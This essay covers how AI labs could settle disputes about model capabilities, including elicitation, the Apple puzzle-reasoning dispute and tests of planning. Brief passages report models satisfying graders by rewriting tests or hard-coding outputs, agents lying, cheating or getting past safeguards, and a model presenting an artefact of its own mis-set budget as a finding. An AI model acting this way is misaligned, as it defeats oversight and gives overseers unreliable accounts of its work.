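# Settling disputes about AI capabilities inside labs through adversarial collaboration

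## What is disputed when people disagree about a model's abilities

People who build and study AI models often disagree about what a particular model can do, such as whether it reasons or could replace a junior researcher. Most of these models are large language models, programs that engineers train first to predict the next piece of text, using vast amounts of it, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Adversarial collaboration is one way to settle such a disagreement. Both sides agree on a test, record their predictions and publish the result together. Psychologists have used this method for decades, but it would be new to the companies that build the most advanced models (the labs, for short).

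Much of the trouble starts before anyone runs a test, because two people who seem to disagree about a model may be talking about different things.

### Capability, performance and elicitation

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do under stated conditions, whereas a performance is what the model did on one occasion. "The model fixed this bug yesterday" reports a performance. "The model fixes bugs of this kind nine times in ten, given an hour and the means to run code" is a capability claim, and it commits the speaker to much more because it covers runs that nobody has watched. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses Harding and Sharadin's definition, under which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model has no obvious counterpart to effort, so in practice the testers have to work to get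 it to perform the task.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. It often includes a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is only a claim about one testing configuration. They cite work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which changing the elicitation mattered much more than changing the model version on some tasks where a model acts as an agent.

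Small handicaps can also add up. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine settings each hold a model to 90% of its ability. If the losses multiply, the model shows only 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what it can do. (They warn that real settings interact, so the losses can't be expected to multiply this neatly.) Yet of the articles they audited in full on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

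A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which lets people compare models. A benchmark score is a model's average performance on those tasks, and a claim about the model's capability is an inference from that score.

### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Saying that a model can do something means, roughly, that there is some reasonable set-up in which it does it reliably. Testers can show this with repeated successes in one such set-up, but repeated failures rule out only the set-up they used.

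Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between performance and competence, the underlying capacity to succeed under ideal conditions. A student who knows the material but freezes in the exam has competence without performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, collect cases where something similar happens to language models, though for more mechanical reasons. In one, Hu and Frank tested in two ways whether models track grammar. The first was to ask a model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and have it reply with a 1 or a 2. The second was to check which sentence the model rated as more probable. Models often did better on the second test. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model can fail at it even if it tracks grammar well.

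Too little computing can have the same effect. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can run more or fewer internal steps before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it handled a sentence about somebody who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but with more steps it favoured "glow sticks", which is right. A tester who stopped the model early would have recorded a failure of common sense.

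AI models can make this mistake about other AI models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models real tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

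Failures are still evidence about what a model can do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) claims only that an isolated failure is "rarely sufficient" to rule a capacity out, and a pattern of failures is stronger evidence. As *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reasonably argues, one wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording, random variation in the output or software that misread the reply, whereas consistent failure across many similar items does point to a weakness. The harder the testers have tried to get a success, the more their failure counts, though someone who believes the model has the ability can always propose another prompt.

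A model can also pass a test without having the ability being tested, most obviously by memorising answers. A model that had stored a giant table of sums would pass an addition test without being able to add, and would fail on a pair of numbers outside the table. Benchmark questions leak easily, because a question entered into a company's chatbot may end up in later training data. Balloccu and colleagues audited 255 studies and found that researchers had exposed roughly 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models under study in about a year (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor).

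A model can also succeed by exploiting the grader. An automatic grader checks something easier to measure than the thing people care about, such as whether a program passes a list of tests, and a model can satisfy the check without doing the work by rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, counts thousands of publicly known cases in which agents lied, cheated or got past safeguards to finish a job. An honest pass can also be luck, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single success does not establish a capacity. Success is therefore the stronger evidence only after somebody has ruled out luck, leakage and cheating.

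### Four kinds of dispute

Some disputes are about words. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that most come down to thinking about something logically and systematically. On Højer's account, a language model is a rule that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and nothing in its training enforces logic, so "inference" would be a better word for what it does. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object that people who dismiss a model as "just" a next-token predictor often fail to name the capacity it lacks. The same logic, they point out, would make humans just "next-child producers". The two papers could agree about every published test score and still disagree. One way to identify such a dispute is to ask each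 side what the model would do differently if the other side were right. Højer offers a measure of how far a model's predictions shift when someone rewrites a problem without changing its logic, which starts to turn the argument into one about evidence.

Other people agree on what the word means but disagree about whether the test was fair. Webb and colleagues gave language models puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", and the models matched or beat the average person. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the scores dropped, and they concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count letter positions, which language models do badly unless they can run code. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the exchange, note that people have to count too, though it may not hold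 them back, especially if they can look back at the alphabet. Everyone accepts that the scores fell, and the dispute is over whether counting is part of the ability or interferes with it. A measurement can also fail for statistical reasons. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that varies school maths problems to test whether models really reason, and challenges firm conclusions in either direction.

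A dispute over mechanism concerns how the model gets its answers. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that models struggled with simple addition when the problem carried distracting meanings, and attributes this to the nature of the models, which it says rely on statistical associations and do no abstract reasoning. Wrong answers alone are weak evidence for that explanation, because many mechanisms could produce the same errors. Millière and Rathkopf describe work on small networks trained to do clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2). Researchers had to look inside such a network to find that it contained both a general method and memorised answers, with the second interfering with the first. Somebody who said that the network had learned to add and somebody who said that it had memorised the answers would both have been partly right.

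People who agree about everything so far can still disagree about extrapolation, the step from test results to real work. Optimists and sceptics can each find support in the results of the Epoch exercise. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements that the group would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues don't think this puts the models most of the way to automation, because any of those pieces would have been rejected or sent back if a person had handed it in, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. However, the group had dropped basic chart-making from the exercise because Fable 5.1 now does it acceptably in one try most of the time.

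### Where the disputes stand in late 2026

It is no longer seriously disputed that AI models can solve hard problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, an employee of Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced together with the company's model Claude. Many mathematicians considered this 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers the most important open problem in their field. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and has passed several independent checks (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Claude could not have memorised the answer, because nobody had it. A month earlier, AI had proved a weaker form, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have since worked through that argument (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann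 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*).

The argument is now about mechanism, reliability, scope, performance on real work, and extrapolation. The Riemann proof came without a version that people could read, and Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages. A proof also shows only that a model succeeded once, not how often it would succeed again. Strength in one field may not carry over to another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but trailed Fable 5.1 on the software index, 164 to 167. Performance on real work also still lags behind benchmark results. In a later round of the Epoch exercise, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's general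 capabilities index. In Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), people wondered whether the Riemann proof marks the beginning of superintelligence, which is a very large extrapolation.

### Why a lab needs an answer, and why papers seldom give one

A lab can't leave such questions open for years, as a university department can, because it has to decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. Some of those decisions depend on capability thresholds, levels of ability that the lab has said will trigger stronger safeguards or further review. Failure is weak evidence of inability, and that matters most in these decisions. To release a model with light safeguards, a lab would like to know that the model *cannot* do some dangerous thing, and the evidence for that consists of failures. Good tests are not enough either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)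 points out that a lab may miss a capability, misjudge its significance, or get an accurate result and let other priorities override it. Overriding a result is presumably easier when half the staff regard it as unfair.

Scientists usually argue about such questions in print, through a paper, a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. The 2025 dispute over reasoning models and puzzles went this way. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought the format inefficient, and McQueen and Müller (2026) agree in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*. These exchanges drag on because the two sides write separately and each can pick the test that suits it. Neither side has to say in advance what result would change its mind, so it can always explain away an unwelcome one.

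Disputes about AI can also go out of date, because the model in question may be out of use by the time a rejoinder appears. Cotra recalls a randomised trial by METR in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make open-source programmers a little slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI.

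In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents work out together, before running an experiment, which one would separate their views. Each tries to specify a result that would count against their own side. Many such projects use a neutral mediator to keep the design and interpretation fair. McQueen and Müller propose a version for disputes that no experiment can readily settle, in which the critic must first build the strongest form of the opposing view, supervised by the person who holds it. This version might suit disputes over words. Nobody appears to have completed an adversarial collaboration on a capability question inside an AI lab, so the case for trying one there rests on experience in other fields.

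Even an agreed test leaves choices to whoever analyses the data. A many-analysts study addresses this by having independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, to see how far their conclusions differ. Given records of a model's runs on a task, for example, teams might disagree about whether to exclude a run that hit its token limit or count it as a failure, and whether to give credit for a right answer in the wrong format. Each choice is defensible, and a lab that hears from only one team can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the analyst's choices.

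## How one set of puzzles led to opposite conclusions about reasoning

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models stopped solving puzzles altogether once the puzzles reached a certain size. Within days, a reply argued that the test was at fault. The two sides disagreed more about what the raw results meant than about the results themselves, and much of the disagreement was about how Apple had set up and scored the puzzles.

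### What Apple tested

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles. They chose puzzles because they could make them bigger without changing the rules, and because familiar maths problems may have leaked into the models' training data.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps the positions of N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four of each colour. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver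 restacks lettered blocks into a given order.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The tests that scored only final answers also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Models had to write out every move without running code. A simulator then played the moves, and a single illegal move failed the whole run, but solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

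On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They mostly failed at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, and at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Two other results suggested that difficulty alone didn't explain the collapse. Near that point, the models wrote less reasoning than they had on easier puzzles, even though they were well below their output limit. They also failed at about the same point when the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general reasoning abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

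The result about algorithms is weaker for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The Hanoi prompt contained the standard recursive method, which leads straight to the answer. The Checker Jumping prompt contained a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it could have had to work through far more than 24 moves.

### The Comment and its standing

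*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short Comment, was the best-known reply to Apple's paper. One of its objections was that the longer answers exceeded the models' token limit. At roughly ten tokens a move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while a list for 13 takes about 82,000 and doesn't. But the models were failing at around eight disks, where the list needs only about 2,600 tokens. The Comment's first version had put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, by assuming that models write out the full list again at every step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen corrected the calculation and argued instead that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model broke off "to avoid making this too long". That would count as a failure under Apple's scoring, but one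 such output doesn't show how often it happened.

The objection to River Crossing was much stronger. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat with three seats. Apple had included such cases and scored the models at zero for not solving them.

Lawsen also asked the models for a program instead of a list of moves. They wrote a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, with "very high accuracy" and in under 5,000 tokens. The Comment gives no exact figures, and Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for a proper sample. Of the four models the Comment names, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in Apple's study. The recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a textbook example, so a model could write it from memory.

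A smaller complaint was that Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find, although the simulator accepted any valid one. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the Comment and was at first its lead author, until Lawsen removed its name because the preprint server doesn't allow AI authors. Lawsen later said the piece was "obvious satire" that readers had taken for ordinary research (Kellogg, 2025, *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*). Researchers went on citing it as a serious reply. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites it under the names of Opus and Lawsen as evidence that many reported failures of reasoning come from limits on length and unclear instructions. The Comment's point about River Crossing doesn't depend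 on whether the piece was satire, and anyone can check it.

### Apple's answer and the Spanish replication

Shojaee and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, where they said the "puzzle dynamics" change. Neither cut affects their main claim, because the models had already collapsed on smaller puzzles.

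They answered the claim about token limits by pointing out that the first mistake came early. With eight disks it was typically around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it was within about the first 100 of 1,023. This is a good answer, because a model that had run out of room would have gone wrong near the end.

They also considered whether randomness caused the collapse. A model picks each token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at temperature zero, failing at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk runs and failed completely only at nine. (No whole number of successes in 25 runs gives 18.2%, so that figure must come from a different number of runs.) In Blocks World the randomness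 helped far more, moving the collapse from four blocks to 30.

This makes random token selection an unlikely main cause, but the test doesn't rule out slips in general, because the most probable token can also be wrong. The eight-disk puzzle also has only one starting position, and without randomness a model should give the same answer every time, so repeated runs amount to a single trial.

The Apple group compared testing models without tools to a maths exam. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can integrate, so letting the student use software would defeat the purpose. Someone on Lawsen's side could answer that a student who writes a correct program for solving integrals has also shown understanding. This disagreement is about what "reasoning" means, so more puzzle results won't settle it.

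*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council, then reran the two most disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request where the previous one ended. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without making an illegal move.

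River Crossing gave the opposite result. The puzzle can be solved with a three-seat boat for up to five pairs, and with a four-seat boat for any number. When the group tested only solvable cases, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues concluded that both sides had valid arguments, since the River Crossing failures had depended on impossible puzzles but output limits couldn't fully explain the Hanoi failures.

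The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and take the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so no crossing can break the puzzle's rule. The same two crossings repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings in total. The puzzles Gemini had trouble with had four or five pairs and only three seats, so this routine wasn't possible.

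The Hanoi result has weaknesses too. The group compared Gemini with Apple's curves for Claude and DeepSeek, so any difference could come from the change of model as well as the change of method. They had to estimate those curves by eye from the published graphs. They also ran only ten trials per setting, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about one time in nine.

### How small errors add up

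Part of the collapse may have a more mundane explanation than either side's. If a model gets each move right independently with the same probability p, it solves a Tower of Hanoi with N disks with probability p^(2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | Tokens (10 per move) | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% | Success at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
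| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle with eight disks in 77% of runs, with ten disks in 36%, and with 15 disks in about six runs per quadrillion. Its accuracy on each move stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Success therefore falls sharply when graphed against the number of disks, though it would decline smoothly if graphed against the number of moves.

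DeepSeek-R1's results fit this quite well. It solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of runs, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy predicts about 3% success on nine disks. At that rate, 25 runs would have a 43% chance of producing no successes, which would look like a total collapse.

A sudden drop is therefore poor evidence about whether a model reasons. Under the formula above, even a solver that knows the right method and rarely makes mistakes will fail abruptly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) contains that formula, but it starts from the idea that genuine algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually as a puzzle grows, while pattern matching should fail abruptly.

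Real errors aren't independent, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies build up in a model's attention mechanism, the part that determines which earlier text bears on the next token, until they cross a threshold and the model writes something wrong. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, the chance of getting c moves right is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), which stays close to 1 for short tasks and then drops. Once the chance of success is low, doubling the number of moves cuts it to about a quarter of its previous value. If errors were independent, doubling would square it, so 10% would become 1%.

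To test this on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a simple rule for finding every move, and labelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. They then asked for the first c moves of the ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. Apple had seen much the same thing and taken it as a sign of a deeper limitation, since the models failed even when given the method. Raju and Netrapalli conclude the opposite. They argue that because the rule left nothing to reason about, the models can't have failed at reasoning.

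Their formula fit well across eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism is right. If errors build up over a long text, the short requests in the Spanish replication should have helped, but it is hard to tell whether they did without a comparison run in which the same model answers in one go.

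### Why short puzzles need another explanation

Occasional slips adding up over many moves can't explain the failures at River Crossing. The puzzle takes 11 moves with three pairs, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve it in 99% of runs. Even at DeepSeek-R1's 99.3%, it would succeed in 93%. A model would have to get about one move in four wrong for its success rate to fall to 5%. A model that errs that often probably has no workable plan or has lost track of the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake by the fourth move.

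Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data may have included few of them. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the difficulty to some versions having few valid solutions. Neither group tested its explanation directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the two-seat puzzles, which include Apple's three-pair puzzle, so the failure on that puzzle doesn't look like a limit of reasoning models in general.

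The calculation also doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how well reasoning scales, while Lawsen attributes it to a sensible decision to stop. A test that recorded more than pass or fail would help separate these explanations. *LEAD* (2026) describes one for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model has to write down each move and the resulting position, so a researcher can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake about where the pieces are. The study also compares models that see their whole history with models that see only the current position.

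### The choices open to any evaluator

The Apple dispute turned on decisions that anyone who tests a model has to make. Most of them had at least one reasonable alternative.

| Choice | Apple's main tests | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Prompt | Ask for the whole solution at once | Ask for a few moves at a time |
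| Budget | Up to 64,000 tokens | Test only puzzles that fit easily within the limit |
| Scaffold | No tools | Let the model write and run code |
| Retries | Average over single attempts | Count a success in any of five attempts |
| Answer parsing | Leave out replies in the wrong format | Count them as failures |
| Metric | Every move must be right | Share of moves that are right |

Two options for each of these seven choices make 2⁷, or 128, different tests, and three options make 2,187. Some of the choices can reverse the headline result on their own. With ten disks, the imaginary model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time scores 36% on a single attempt. It scores 89% if it gets five attempts and only one has to succeed, and 99.9% if the evaluator reports the share of moves that were right.

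Tools also matter a lot. When Srivastava and colleagues took them away on a broad set of algorithmic problems, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured the effect of apparently trivial choices on small open-weight models. They ran each test with five versions of the prompt and 500 questions per version. When the prompt put the instruction before the text instead of next to where the model answers, all five of their main models became less accurate at sorting news stories by topic and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points, with the largest drop for Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 75% to 28% on the news stories. The same change made little difference on two reasoning benchmarks.

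The scoring rule had an even larger effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason step by step through multiple-choice science questions, but their scoring program checked for the answer only at the start of the reply or of its last line. Average accuracy was 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they extracted answers from the same replies in two better ways, accuracy rose to 76% and 81%. With the better method, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. The models in this study had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the largest commercial models may give steadier results. In the study, though, bigger models weren't reliably less sensitive to the prompt.

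### Newer models, and what both sides could have agreed first

Later models still collapse in this way. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models and left out puzzles whose solutions wouldn't fit comfortably in the token budget, which avoids one of Lawsen's objections. Most of the open models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with six or more disks. Reasoning models lasted longer, going wrong at around move 89 of a 127-move puzzle, compared with move 23 for ordinary models.

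In April 2026 Utsho and colleagues reported results on nine kinds of puzzle, using models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy again dropped sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Their scoring program for Checker Jumping also has a flaw. As printed, it lets a checker jump over one of its own colour, which the rules forbid. The error makes the test too lenient, so it can't have caused the drop.

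Newer models have overtaken GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the points at which those two fail are a poor guide to where GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would fail. A post on the Alignment Forum, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, urged similar caution about the Apple paper. It argued that one more paper shouldn't much change anyone's view of the basic limits of language models, because researchers had been arguing for years about whether such limits exist and whether they matter in practice.

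Several disputed points needed no experiment. The rule for which River Crossing puzzles have a solution had already been published, and simple arithmetic shows how many disks a puzzle can have before its written solution exceeds 64,000 tokens. The two sides could also have measured each model's accuracy per move on small puzzles and used it to predict how often the model would solve larger ones. Only a success rate clearly below that prediction would have been evidence of a problem beyond the accumulation of occasional errors.

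They could also have written down beforehand what each expected, which is the simplest form of preregistration. If Lawsen was right about length, the model should succeed again when it writes only a few moves at a time, whereas if Apple was right, it should still fail. For a fair comparison, they would have had to run the same model both ways and agree in advance on the number of runs and how to score a model that stops halfway through a correct list.

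They would probably not have agreed on whether writing a program counts as reasoning, but they could have tested the ability to write one as a separate claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could apparently write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks but not reliably list the moves for eight.

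## Turning "does it plan?" into claims that can be tested

The argument over Apple's puzzles went on so long partly because the two sides had never agreed what a model would have to do to count as reasoning. Settling such a dispute starts with operationalisation, which means choosing a measurable outcome to stand for an abstract term. Planning is a good example because researchers have tested it in several ways and published answers that seem to contradict each other. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal, and in what order. Few people would object to that definition, but it doesn't specify what to measure.

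The claim that a model plans can be read in three ways. On the behavioural reading, the model solves planning problems that are new to it, even when they are disguised. On the mechanistic reading, it represents a future step internally, and changing that representation changes what it writes. On the practical reading, it can complete a long project. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

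### Solving new planning problems

The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Apple also used. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the solver can only pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks. It can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues built the PlanBench benchmark around problems of this kind and found that language models couldn't reliably solve even small ones.

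They also had reason to expect failure, because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. Kambhampati and colleagues argued that such a system can't be doing "principled reasoning on its own" (quoted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the plan?*). On this view, the models were matching patterns from their training data.

Disguised problems test that explanation. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the names. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), it is meant to test whether models rely on common-sense knowledge and how much worse they perform without it. A solver that works from the rules alone should do equally well on both versions, but early models failed almost completely on the disguised one.

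Some recent models score close to the maximum on PlanBench. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports scores on four of its problem sets, two of them disguised. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% without help. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, but its scores varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 23 points. A scaffold of agents working in a formal planning language raised its average to 91.6%. With the same scaffold, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on three of the sets, and it did much worse without the scaffold.

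PlanBench's Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on much harder problems, with 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models got a formal description of each task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no tools. A program checked every plan. The researchers then replaced all the names with random strings and ran the tasks again. For comparison, they ran classical planners, which search systematically for a plan, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

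| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's results are what the sceptics would have predicted, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's are hard to reconcile with their explanation. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training data. But its net loss was seven tasks both in those four domains, from 104 to 97, and in the four it never recognised, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained its success, most of the losses should have come in the domains it didn't recognise.

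A sceptic can make a stronger case by asking what kind of problem the models solve. They were strongest in domains where the same actions repeat. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, one such domain, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This always works, so a plan hundreds of steps long may involve very little looking ahead. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest one is much harder, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

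Added complications also lower performance, at least for older models. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent running OpenAI's o3 solved only 70% of the Blocksworld tasks that required moves that don't directly build the goal. It also did worse when blocks had different sizes or when it could see only part of the scene.

### Finding a plan inside the model

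The best-known evidence for the mechanistic reading is about poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, picks the rhyming word first and writes towards it, or chooses it only when it reaches the end of the line.

The researchers studied the model through an approximate copy built from 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written the second line. Suppressing both and adding a feature for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break.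 Suppressing "rabbit" alone also changed the middle of the line, since "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. One printed example, from an injection of "rabbit", ends in "a timid hare", so it isn't clear how strictly the researchers counted matches. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the method missed some plans or Claude doesn't always plan.

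Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a definition with two conditions. A model plans forward if some internal representation causes it to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write a context that suits that word. Being able to read a future word from the model's internal state isn't enough to show planning, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 needs no plan even though its future outputs are predictable.

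Hanna and Ameisen tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" only if "accountant" is coming. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Removing the features for "accountant" and similar words hurt performance in those cases, and boosting them helped. This is planning over a very short distance. The evidence from rhyming couplets was weaker. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did.

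Maar and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, and called implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They took the average difference in internal state between first lines with two different rhymes and added it at the end of a new first line. The models then usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed normally.

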